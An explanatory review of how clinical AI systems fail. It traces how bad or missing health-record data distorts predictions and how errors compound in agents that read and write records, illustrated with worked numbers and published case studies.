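# How Clinical AI Systems Fail, How Bad Data Causes It, and What Clinicians Should Be Told

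## What counts as a failure of a clinical AI system?

Clinical AI systems are programs that use statistics or machine learning (in which software learns patterns from past examples) to help care for patients. Some estimate a patient's risk of an illness, and some read scans. Newer ones write notes, answer questions about a patient or place orders. Most draw on the electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, results, medicines and diagnoses. The US government's health technology office, ASTP (2025), reported that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the record in 2024.

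Deciding what counts as a failure of a clinical AI system is difficult because a wrong result can start with a blood sample, a typing error, the software or the person reading the screen, and these often look the same from the outside.

### Five kinds of system

A risk prediction model turns data from a patient's medical record into a score, such as the probability that the patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic, a large US maker of medical record software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, describes it as widely deployed in hospitals.

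Image-reading software takes a picture and returns a finding. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous system for primary care that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes. Its designers decided in advance what question it would answer and what steps it would follow.

Language-model assistants are more open-ended. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. An assistant built on one can answer questions about a patient or summarise years of notes. At Stanford Health Care, thousands of clinicians and patients have access to a conversational tool for querying records, according to the Digital Medicine Society's report *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026).

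Note-writing tools draft a note from a recording of the visit. Epic's AI Charting does this and also recommends orders (TechTarget, *Epic's AI Charting goes live*). Once a clinician signs the draft, it becomes part of the record, so any error in it becomes bad data for every system that later uses the record.

A clinical agent is a language model that uses software tools to search the record and, in some cases, write to it. Fan and colleagues contrast agents with older systems, which map an input directly to an output. An agent breaks a task into steps, chooses tools, keeps intermediate results and revises its course. According to Epic's chief medical officer in TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, for example, software reads a chest X-ray report, enters an incidental finding in the patient's record and schedules the follow-up appointment. In February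 2026, hospital executives interviewed for Becker's *Health systems scale AI agents* still described most of their agents as administrative, with clinical use at an early stage. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic's agents can now perform tasks in other companies' applications as well.

Product names are a poor guide to these kinds. Oracle's "Clinical AI Agent" summarises records, transcribes dictation and suggests billing codes, according to TechTarget's *Oracle Health upgrades AI agent with coding, charting features*. For safety, it is more useful to know what the software can read and change.

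### From measurement to action

In any kind of clinical AI system, a patient's data goes through much the same steps: measurement, entry in the record, retrieval, reasoning, output, the clinician's decision, and action. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals review AI failures case by case, as surgeons review deaths and complications. It illustrates the method with invented patients, and one of these cases shows how the steps work.

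One of these cases involves a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who sees a new primary care doctor. She takes methotrexate, which patients with her disease take once a week and which can kill them if they take it daily. Her old clinic's records list 10 mg with no frequency. Her pill bottle is labeled "daily", and she asks for a refill. The language model recommends 10 mg every day, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks. The written case ends there, so what happens to her before and after is hypothetical.

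- Measurement: a nurse draws blood and a laboratory counts the cells and tests the liver. Her results are normal. If the nurse had put her label on another patient's tube, they could look equally normal while the drug was already damaging her bone marrow.
- Entry: the old clinic recorded the dose and left out the frequency. The gap is the failure, and the wrong word on the bottle fills it.
- Retrieval: the software fetches her data. It may return an outdated medication list, or another patient's. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, who test agents by feeding them faulty tool responses, insist on the difference between a response that looks valid and valid evidence. The data has to belong to the right patient and fit the requested test, status and time.
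- Reasoning: the model combines what it has. In this case it fails to connect methotrexate, arthritis and "daily" into a danger.
- Output: the doctor reads a short, confident recommendation with no question about the schedule. The model's standing instructions told it to name any missing information on which a recommendation depended. It named none.
- Clinician's decision: the doctor, short of time and reassured by normal blood tests, signs. The tendency to follow a system's output when other evidence speaks against it has a name, automation bias.
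- Action: the order goes to the pharmacy. If an agent sends it and the connection drops before a reply arrives, a second attempt may create a duplicate prescription, and giving up may leave the patient with none.

Mui and colleagues warn against blaming a failure entirely on the software or entirely on the clinician. Their reviewers look for where the risk began and where it spread. They judge the system's output by comparing it with an "expected safe output", which is what a safe system would have produced from the same input. This can be a request for clarification or a refusal.

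The model could have detected the missing frequency from its input and given a safe answer, but it didn't. The swapped blood tube would be undetectable from the input, so even a perfect model would get the result wrong. It makes more sense to count any wrong or incomplete result as a failure of the AI system than to count only the first kind, because the doctor who acts on the result is exposed to both and both harm the patient in the same way. Each record of a failure should also include where in the chain it began, since that determines who can fix it.

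A recommendation can be a failure even if it harms no one. If a pharmacist catches the daily dose, the recommendation was still a failure, and Mui and colleagues include such near-misses in their reviews. For agents, Zhan and colleagues use a strict standard they call safe success, which requires a correct answer and a record that contains every change the task required and no forbidden change. Inaction can also count as a failure, because an agent that holds back from a doubtful order may avoid the forbidden change but leave the patient without a drug she needs.

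### The vocabulary of failure

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, including its trigger and consequence. In the methotrexate case, the trigger is an outside record with no dosing frequency, and the consequence is a toxic dose. A single case cannot establish that the pattern recurs, which would require testing the model on many similar refills. Authors use the term differently. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reserves "failure mode" for what an observer can see and uses "failure reason" for the underlying cause. Developers need to know the cause to repair the system, while clinicians benefit more from knowing the trigger because they can then tell when to double-check.

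A failure rate is the number of failures per stated unit, such as an alert, note or patient. The unit matters because one patient can suffer several failures. The NHS study, for example, counted 178 failures in 148 patients.

A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that carries no sign that anything went wrong. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives three conditions for one: the request to the tool appears to succeed, the information returned is inadequate for the task, and nobody downstream learns of the limitation. The paper studied databases for biological research rather than patient records, but its example carries over easily. An agent queries a database of 10,000 records, receives only the first 1,000, and reports on "the records" as if it had seen them all. A loud failure, such as an error message, would at least have prompted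 someone to look again.

Two kinds of failure are specific to systems that generate text. A hallucination is content that the source doesn't support, such as a note that mentions chest pain when the patient never did. An omission is important information in the source that the system leaves out, such as a penicillin allergy the patient described. Omissions are probably harder to catch on review, because the doctor can see a false sentence on the page but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing.

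The three main measures of a system that classifies patients as positive or negative are sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sepsis model runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. With a sensitivity of 80% it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. With a specificity of 90% it also flags 95 of the 950 patients who do not have sepsis. That makes 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct:

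positive predictive value = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

So a model with respectable-looking figures can be wrong in seven alerts out of ten. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed cases, because a nurse who answers one finds a patient without sepsis. The model produces no alert for the 10 patients it misses, so each one is a silent failure unless somebody notices the illness by other means.

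### Explanation, uncertainty and disclosure

Clinicians often hear that AI should be "transparent", and the word covers at least three different things.

An explanation gives the reason for one output. For example, the model recommended daily methotrexate because the pill bottle carried that schedule. A statement of uncertainty attaches a degree of confidence to one output, such as a 70% chance that this schedule is correct. Calibration is how closely such figures match how often the system is right. Disclosure means telling users about limitations and failures, in a document or at the moment of use. For example, users might be told that this assistant sometimes repeats an unsafe schedule when outside records lack a frequency, and how often it did so per thousand refills tested.

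Any of the three can be present without the others. Even if the explanation about the pill bottle were entirely correct, the dose would still be dangerous. The doctor cannot learn anything about the trigger from a high confidence figure. A disclosure describes the system's behaviour over many patients, so the doctor cannot use it to determine whether today's answer is wrong. Language models can also produce fluent explanations of their reasoning that nobody can verify. Fan and colleagues recommend judging agents by what can be observed, such as the tools they called and the sources they retrieved, and add that citations do not prove that an answer is based on them.

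Policy language tends to blur these distinctions. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, resolved at its 2026 annual meeting to promote "transparency and explainability" so that physicians have enough information to make sound decisions. The AMA's example of such information is the grading and sources of the medical evidence, which help a doctor weigh a recommendation but do not describe how the tool goes wrong.

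A disclosure is honest if it is accurate, it includes every failure that would change a clinician's decision, and the clinician can use it when making that decision.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" is accurate, but it gives a doctor no reason to treat a methotrexate refill differently from any other. A long technical manual might list every known failure and still be useless in a ten-minute appointment. Model cards, which the AMA likens to nutrition labels, are shorter, but the people writing them may be tempted to keep the common failures and drop the rare ones. For a drug like methotrexate, a failure that occurs once in several thousand refills and can kill the patient belongs on the label ahead of a frequent spelling error.

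Even a careful developer can disclose only the failures it has found, and people find silent failures least often. Mui and colleagues expect the same bias in hospital reviews, with staff more likely to report a near-miss when they recognise that AI played a part. A short list of known failures may therefore mean that the product is safe or that the developer didn't search thoroughly, and readers need to know how the developer searched to tell which.

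### Why the clinician depends on others

The clinician remains responsible for the decision. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes physicians responsible for integrating the evidence, balancing the risks and deciding, and accountable for the result. DiMe describes legal and professional standards the same way, but notes that the limits and failure modes of these systems are "not always visible" to the physicians held responsible. DiMe describes a "human in the loop" as only a position in a workflow. Real oversight requires time, information and the authority to overrule the system.

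Information is the part that clinicians are least able to supply themselves. TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR-integrated predictive AI spikes* reports that most US hospitals with predictive AI use models from their record software vendor. The developer typically holds the test results and the details of the training data. Mui and colleagues note that a hospital trying to reconstruct an event may lack access to the model version, the hidden instructions, the activity logs and the origin of the source data, particularly when a vendor controls the tool. The hospital holds information that an individual doctor may never see, such as local settings and reports from other departments.

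Doctors cannot learn the rate of a rare failure from their own experience alone. Suppose an assistant mishandles one refill in 1,000 and a doctor handles 200 a year. She would meet the failure about once in five years, and if it is silent she might not recognise it. To learn the rate, someone has to pool cases across many doctors or test the system deliberately.

At an AMA discussion covered by Medical Economics, one panellist accepted that physicians are ultimately responsible for outcomes, but also called for mandatory transparency from developers. Christopher Myers, a management researcher, puts more of the burden on employers. He told Medical Economics that expecting physicians to understand and apply AI perfectly on their own is like expecting pilots to design their aircraft in flight, and he and his co-authors want health care organisations to provide training, feedback and support.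 Both proposals are needed, because a hospital can hardly train its staff to watch for a failure that the developer has not disclosed, and a disclosure will not help the doctor reviewing the methotrexate refill if it stays in the purchasing department.

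## How does a wrong or missing entry become a wrong prediction?

A prediction model works only from the entries in the record, and it processes a mistyped potassium level the same way as a correct one. How much damage a bad entry does depends on the kind of error and on whether the model's training data had the same flaw.

### What good data means

Data quality is how complete, correct, current and consistent data is for a given use. A diagnosis code that is good enough for a bill may be too crude for predicting who will need intensive care. Researchers have proposed several competing lists of the dimensions of data quality. *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records* (Lim, An and colleagues, 2026) describes the main lists, including a 2016 framework that added conformance (the data follows the expected format) and plausibility (the value could be true).

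*Whom Should We Regard as Responsible for Health Record Inaccuracies* (Akgün and Feder, 2025) describes a 43-year-old woman who had two COVID-19 shots at another clinic, so her own doctor's record shows none. Her doctor can ask her about this, but a model that reads the record can't, and it will treat her as unvaccinated unless someone has designed it otherwise.

Researchers check for missing values more often than for wrong ones. *Electronic Health Record Data Quality and Performance Assessments* (Penev, Buchanan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 studies, of which 21 assessed completeness and 14 assessed correctness. This is probably because software can count empty fields by itself, but checking whether a filled field is right requires a trustworthy second source.

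Gaps in patient records are hard to count. Lim and colleagues examined the records of 1.8 million patients at a South Korean hospital and found missing or placeholder values in 23.8% of rows of clinical observations and 4% of rows of measurements such as laboratory results. These percentages cover only rows that exist, so they leave out blood tests that nobody ordered.

### How often records are wrong

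*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems in 2017. Of the 136,815 people invited, 21.7% responded. Among the 22,889 who had read at least one note and answered the questions about errors, 4,830 (21%) reported a mistake other than a misspelling, and 2,043 of those (42%) called it somewhat or very serious. Together, the much-cited 21% and 42% figures mean that about 9% of all the readers reported a serious mistake.

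Nobody checked whether these reports were correct. *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* notes that some may be disagreements with a doctor, and it found a lower rate, 12.4% of 210 patients. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* found a rate of 17.8% among 445 patients. But patients also miss errors. For example, few could spot a mistyped laboratory value. In the survey by Bell and colleagues, 27% of people who had read four or more notes reported a mistake, compared with 10% of those who had read one.

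The descriptions of very serious mistakes are more useful for thinking about AI than the headline rate. Of the 356 that the researchers could classify, 27.5% concerned a diagnosis, 14% medicines or allergies, and 6.5% information about a different patient. One patient found a tenfold dose error in a note that another doctor was using to plan an infusion.

Copying spreads mistakes like these. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes from one US health system, counting a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the patient's notes. Overall, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

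In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) checked copied passages in trainee doctors' notes from one intensive care unit against orders, drug charts and imaging reports. Of 173 notes, 149 (86%) had at least one error in the copied text, and the average was about three per note. Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, and another 11% were outdated statements. One outdated passage still described the patient as improving and coming off dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, after staff had restarted it. The reviewer did not check the typed text, so we can't tell from this study whether copying produces more errors than typing.

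Notes also disagree with the rest of the record. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to compare 105 notes with the structured tables, which hold coded data such as prescriptions and test results. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Of 8,042 items in the notes, 2,195 (27%) had no adequate support in the tables. The share was 42% in discharge summaries, which the next doctor is likely to read first.

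A mismatch between the notes and the tables does not show which is wrong, and some of these items may never have been entered in a table. Mismatches still matter for AI because a risk model that uses the tables and a language model that uses the notes may have different information about the same patient.

### A flawless rule on a flawed record

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients are allergic to penicillin. Their records list 80% of the true allergies and wrongly list an allergy for 2% of the other patients. A rule that never malfunctions raises an alert whenever a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a listed allergy. If doctors prescribe penicillin to 1,000 of these patients, the results are as follows.

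| | Allergy listed (alert) | Allergy not listed (no alert) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not allergic | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The rule misses 20 of the 100 allergic patients, and 18 of its 98 alerts (about 18%) are false. Rewriting the rule would not change either error rate.

A tester could easily overlook this. If the tester treats the recorded allergy list as the truth, the rule scores 100%. Even when checked against the real allergies, it is right for 962 of 1,000 patients, but the 20 patients it silently fails are people it exists to protect.

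### Random measurement error

The allergy rule follows fixed instructions, but a trained model is more complicated because it also learned from flawed data. The simplest flaw to analyse is random noise in a measurement.

Take blood pressure. Each reading is the patient's true usual pressure plus some noise, from a loose cuff or a stressful morning. Suppose a model fits a straight line to predict strokes from these readings. The slope of the line is the covariance of reading and outcome (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of the readings (how far they spread). Noise that has nothing to do with strokes adds nothing to the covariance, but it does widen the spread of the readings. The slope therefore shrinks, by a factor that statisticians call attenuation:

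attenuation factor = signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If true blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, the signal variance is 225. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, its variance is 100. The factor is 225 / (225 + 100), or about 0.69, so the model learns only 69% of the real effect of blood pressure. Having several predictors complicates this, because a model may shift weight from a badly measured variable to a well-measured one correlated with it.

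For readings that noisy, the smaller slope gives the best straight-line prediction, because an extreme reading is partly due to chance. The slope becomes wrong when the noise changes between development and use. Suppose the developers averaged three readings per patient, which cuts the noise variance to 33 and raises the factor to 0.87. If a clinic then feeds the model single readings, the predictions react about 26% too strongly to each one.

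### Error that differs between groups

Collecting more data averages out random noise, which raises readings as often as it lowers them, but it does not average out errors that tend to go in one direction for some patients. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of fingertip oximeter that England's health service had supplied to COVID-19 patients at home. The researchers paired 11,018 oximeter readings from 903 intensive care patients with laboratory measurements of arterial blood, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

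Even a difference this small matters because patients in the home scheme were supposed to seek help at a reading of 94% or below, and many readings lie close to that line. When the blood measurement was 92% or lower, the oximeter still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin, depending on the device.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) explains that subtracting each group's average error fails because the groups differ in the whole distribution of errors as well as in the average. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (2026), the calculated chance that true oxygen is below 88% when the reading is 94% is 14% for Black patients and 7% for White patients. The calculation uses an average error of 1.16 points with a standard deviation of 4.48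 for Black patients, and 0.44 with 3.80 for White patients. Setting both averages to zero in the same formula still gives chances of about 9% and 6%, because the errors vary more for Black patients.

A model that uses oxygen readings also takes in this error. *Bias in vital signs* (2025) tested whether software could guess patients' ethnicity from their heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of the target group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with oxygen measured through an arterial line. The oximeter evidently adds information about ethnicity that a model can detect.

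How much harm follows is less certain. A 2024 systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, concluded that hidden low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients but found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about differences in clinical outcomes.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Laboratory tests are rarely missing by accident. Doctors order lactate, a blood test that helps judge the severity of sepsis, when a patient worries them. A blank lactate field therefore means that somebody looked at the patient and probably was not worried.

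A model can learn to associate blank fields with low risk, and in the hospital where it learned this, it will usually be right. But it will be wrong about a patient whose doctor missed her sepsis and so didn't order a lactate test. The model lowers her risk score because the lactate field is blank, and the doctor may then take the low score as independent evidence that she is fine, although it reflects the doctor's own earlier judgement.

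If doctors test some groups less readily than others, the missing results can lead to wrong predictions in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care*, a literature review, cites studies of sepsis models showing that unequal ordering of tests such as lactate can introduce bias into the models. The effect seems to depend on how much discretion doctors have over testing. In *Bias in vital signs*, how often staff measured vital signs predicted ethnicity only weakly (an AUC of 0.57), and the paper suggests that this is because staff take vital signs so routinely.

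### Wrong answers in the training data

A model learns from past cases, each paired with an answer that developers call the label. The label may be a diagnosis code, a specialist's reading of an image or a later event such as death. If the label is wrong, the model learns to reproduce the error.

If diagnosis codes capture 70% of true sepsis cases and never list sepsis falsely, only 35% of patients with a true risk of 50% will have the code, and a model trained perfectly on those codes will predict a 35% risk for them. The model still ranks patients in the right order as long as the codes miss the same share of everyone's cases. The order can change if the codes capture 90% of cases in one group and 50% in another. A patient in the first group with a true risk of 40% then scores 36%, and a patient in the second with a true risk of 60% scores 30%, so the model ranks the higher-risk patient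 lower.

In the best-known real case, the label was accurate but measured the wrong thing. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Bias in Burn Care* recounts how Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that used health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. It underestimated the risk of Black patients, who received fewer resources despite being as ill or more so. Human labelling can go wrong in a similar way. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) notes that dermatologists who label training images do less well on darker skin.

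Label errors are hard to find because developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data. The test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes, so a model that has learned them scores higher. Only an independent check, such as a biopsy for a skin image or a careful chart review for sepsis, would reveal the errors.

### When the data changes

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. It can make predictions worse even when every entry is correct.

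The invented sepsis model in the previous section has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. When 5% of patients had sepsis, about 30% of its alerts were correct. On a ward where 1% of patients have sepsis, the same software would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones among 1,000 patients, so about 7% of its alerts would be correct. Any model sold to many hospitals, including the Epic Sepsis Model, faces this problem.

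Changes other than those in the patients can also matter. A laboratory may buy a new analyser, or a new screening programme may find mild cases that used to be missed. Documentation habits also drift. In the health system that Steinkamp and colleagues studied, a model trained on notes from 2015 would have been processing much more repetitive notes by 2020. Even the names of database fields can matter. When Kwon and colleagues gave unfamiliar names to the tables and columns used by EHR-Inspector, their language-model tool for finding mismatches between notes and tables, its combined accuracy score fell from 74.4 to 69.7.

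### An experiment with misspelled notes

Few studies deliberately add errors to clinical data and measure the effect. *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (Sarwar et al., 2025) does this for free-text notes, and also measures the effect of cleaning up notes that were already bad.

For the first part, the researchers used notes from MIMIC-III, which they treated as free of errors. The task was to predict death from notes written in the first 24 hours of intensive care. There were 35,774 patients, of whom 11.8% died. The researchers added errors to the notes by using misspellings generated by Mixtral, an openly available language model, and by deleting spaces between words, especially around punctuation. They made versions of the notes with errors in 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of words.

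The second part used notes from 26 Australian aged care homes, which contained misspellings such as "tioleted" for "toileted". The researchers used Mixtral to estimate the error rate, which came to 7.5% of words, and to correct the notes. In a sample that people had corrected by hand, Mixtral's corrections lowered the error rate from 7.5% to 3.4%. The researchers then compared predictions of falls and depression from the original and corrected notes for 6,336 residents.

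The team turned the notes into numbers in several ways. The simplest, called TF-IDF, counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The others used embeddings, in which a neural network represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Five kinds of classifier made the predictions. The team trained them on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

Performance held up reasonably well while fewer than 10% of words contained errors, and fell more clearly from 10% upward. The paper calls this decline significant, although its results section also describes the overall drop in AUC as "not substantial". Consistent with this pattern, cleaning the aged care notes, which started with errors in fewer than 10% of words, changed the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.004. Word counts did better than embeddings throughout. Embeddings combined with XGBoost, a popular classifier, lost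 accuracy even below 10%, so not every design can tolerate low error rates.

The 10% threshold is a rough guide at best. The researchers tested in steps of five percentage points, on one prediction task, and could not publish the detailed aged care results for commercial reasons. Mixtral, the model they used to measure errors, was also unreliable. It flagged ordinary medical abbreviations as errors and reported misspellings that were not in the text, such as "angly" in a note that had "angry". It detected errors correctly in 63% of notes according to the abstract, but in 45% according to the results section, which lists another 17% with a single mistaken word. Those two figures add up to 62%, which may explain the discrepancy.

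A larger limitation is that the experiment covered only misspellings and missing spaces, not wrong doses, a missing "no", or a paragraph about another patient. The notes used as the clean version came from the same database in which Kwon and colleagues found that 27% of items lacked support in the tables, so "high quality" here mostly means correctly spelled.

### Why a good average can hide a dangerous error

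The models probably still worked because notes are repetitive. If a nurse misspells "pneumonia" once, the notes still mention the antibiotics, the X-ray and the oxygen mask, which also indicate that the patient is sick. A risk score built from thousands of words can be accurate even without some of them.

Other facts appear only once, or appear many times because people copied a single entry. A patient in the survey by Bell and colleagues reported that she was advised to end a pregnancy that had supposedly failed, because the sac had reached 25 mm with no embryo visible. She compared the note with her ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm. A long note with one misplaced decimal point has a tiny error rate, and the rest of the note could have looked normal.

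Such cases barely change average scores. If a third of the patients in the death-prediction task were used for testing, about 1,400 patients in the test set died. Suppose the model gives one of these patients the highest risk ranking, and a data error then moves her to the lowest. The AUC falls by 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. Five such patients would lower it by less than 0.004, which most readers would attribute to chance.

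How much bad data a system can tolerate depends on how it uses the data. A score that combines many weak clues may still work with an error rate of several percent. An allergy alert or a dose calculation depends on one or two entries, so the average quality of the record is a poor guide to the risk to a given patient. A sensible test for such a system would corrupt the critical entries one at a time and count the dangerous outputs.

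### Remedies and their costs

Range checks are the easiest defence against wrong entries. Software can reject a body temperature of 370 °C, or a treatment date before the patient's birth. These checks miss errors that look plausible, such as an oximeter reading of 95% from a patient whose true level is 90%. Narrower limits catch more errors but also start to reject real extreme values, which tend to come from the sickest patients.

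Imputation lets a model run when a field is empty by filling the gap with an estimate from the patient's other data or from similar patients. It generally assumes that patients without a test resemble tested patients whose other data looks the same. That is doubtful for lactate, because doctors test the patients they are worried about. A filled-in value also looks like a measured one unless the system records which values were estimated and carries the added uncertainty into its output.

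A missingness indicator is an extra variable that records whether a test took place. It lets the model use the fact that a field is blank without inventing a value, but it also makes the model depend on local ordering habits. If the hospital later adds lactate to a standard panel for everyone, the lactate indicator immediately stops meaning what it did when the model was trained.

Language models can correct text or look for contradictions, but their output also needs checking. EHR-Inspector did best with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the more lenient of two scoring methods, it correctly judged 73% to 80% of the items that human annotators had marked, depending on the type of note. About 28% of its own verdicts were wrong. The notes contained 77 items on average, so a hospital that ran the tool on every note might get some twenty wrong verdicts per note that someone would have to sort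 through. The tool's most common fault was that it stopped searching the tables too early.

Correcting an entry at its source is the only remedy that recovers the true value, and it takes staff time. In the allergy example, a pharmacist who interviews the 98 patients with a listed allergy will remove about one false entry for every five interviews. To find the 20 unlisted allergies, the pharmacist must interview the other 902 patients, or about 45 for each allergy found. This takes far more time but prevents the more dangerous error.

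Patients or better software could do some of this work. Bell and colleagues suggest inviting patients to report very serious mistakes. That would help some patients more than others, since 26% of respondents with a master's or doctoral degree had found a mistake, compared with 12% of those with a high school education or less. Akgün and Feder propose automatic links to pharmacies and vaccination registries. Steinkamp and colleagues would replace the daily copying of notes with a shared document that records its past versions. They warn against simply banning copy and paste, because clinicians copy to keep important facts in view. Correcting the original entry doesn't correct copies in later notes, and software that writes notes can add more copies.

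A model trained on worse data can make wrong predictions when the data improve. A model trained on single blood pressure readings learns a slope 0.69 times the true effect. If the clinic starts averaging three readings, the slope should be 0.87 times the true effect, and the old model will understate the risk of patients with high pressure until someone retrains it. A hospital that cleans up its records therefore needs to retest its models.

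## How do data errors travel through an agent that reads and writes records?

During a task, a clinical agent reads the record many times and may also change it, whereas a risk model reads its inputs once and returns one score. An error from an early search can therefore affect what the agent searches for next, what it recommends and what other systems later read.

### How an agent works through a record

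*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each agent uses a language model that receives a written task and a list of 14 tools. Nine tools search the record, four create orders, referrals, appointments or messages in it, and one saves a file. The model then works in a loop.

1. Query: the model picks a tool and fills in the search terms, such as a patient number and a diagnosis code. A search term that is too narrow, or a number that belongs to someone else, starts an error here.
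2. Result: software runs the search and adds the answer to a running transcript. The answer may be out of date, incomplete or about another patient. The software also cuts any answer longer than 10,000 characters, and adds a message about the cut so that the model can search again more narrowly.
3. Reasoning: the model processes the whole transcript and interprets it. It can misread a correct result or pass over it.
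4. Further query: the interpretation determines the next search. After a wrong interpretation, the agent may search only for data that bears on the wrong diagnosis.
5. Write: the model places an order or saves a document. If that goes into the record, so does the error.

The agent's transcript keeps growing until the task ends. A wrong result from an early search stays in it, along with whatever the model wrote about that result, and every later step takes both as input.

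### How errors add up

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, and an error at one step has no bearing on errors at the others. The chance that all n steps go right is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 2% error rate at each step has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of completing ten steps without an error. It therefore makes at least one error in almost one out of five ten-step tasks. The tasks in PhysicianBench need 27 tool calls on average, and at the same error rate only 58% of runs that long would be free of errors.

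Errors in the steps are not independent when the steps rely on the same wrong fact. Suppose instead that the agent reasons perfectly but starts from a medication list that is wrong for 2% of patients, and that all ten steps depend on this list. Then 98% of runs have no errors, which is better than before, but in the other 2% all ten steps are wrong in the same way. If the list has the patient from the first section taking methotrexate daily, the refill quantity, the message to the patient and the visit note will all be based on daily dosing, so a doctor who compares them will find no contradiction.

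Shared errors also make double-checking much less useful. If an agent works out a dose twice from two unrelated sources, each wrong 2% of the time, both results are wrong in one case out of 2,500. If both calculations use the same medication list, and that list is wrong 2% of the time, both results are wrong in one case out of 50, the same rate as for a single calculation.

Real agents fall somewhere between these two extremes, and later steps sometimes correct earlier errors, so the 82% figure is only illustrative.

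### A diagnosis that changed on the way

Liu and colleagues describe one failed run in detail. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the patient was a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. She had written to her doctor that she had fatigue, unstable blood pressure and a fast heartbeat even though she was taking replacement hormones.

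Treatment depends on the type of disease. In the primary type, the glands are damaged and usually also make too little aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt and water. Patients then need a second drug, fludrocortisone, to replace it. In the secondary type, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still produce aldosterone. This woman had the secondary type, caused by long-term steroid eye drops and opioid use, so fludrocortisone was not indicated. It can lower potassium and raise blood pressure, and hers was already high.

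The agent retrieved her list of diagnoses early on. The list included the code E27.40, and Liu and colleagues count the agent's failure to mention this code as its retrieval error. But E27.40 stands for unspecified adrenal insufficiency, so it could not have shown whether her disease was primary or secondary. The decisive evidence was a telephone note that the agent retrieved later, which described "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" diagnosed in 2019 and gave the cause. The agent called this note very informative, but then wrote a management plan that described her disease as most consistent with the primary type.

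Its main evidence for adrenal failure was a high level of renin, which rises when the body is short of aldosterone. But her aldosterone in the same set of results was 37 ng/dL, which is hard to reconcile with failing adrenal glands. She was also taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that raises renin by itself. Based on this wrong interpretation, the plan recommended starting fludrocortisone, and the closing summary listed the drug's absence from her prescriptions as a critical gap, although her medication list was correct.

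Some of the agent's searches also missed records without reporting an error. A search for diagnosis code E03 returned nothing, although the list already contained E03.9 (hypothyroidism), and a search for E27.4 missed E27.40. The tool apparently matched only complete codes. An empty result for E23, the heading for an underactive pituitary gland, was therefore no evidence against a pituitary problem. The transcript doesn't show whether these empty results influenced the diagnosis.

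The run also shows how hard it can be to classify failures. According to Liu and colleagues, the plan included an urgent cardiology referral that the agent never ordered. But the published part of the plan recommends the referral only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If that was the whole recommendation, the agent had no referral to order yet.

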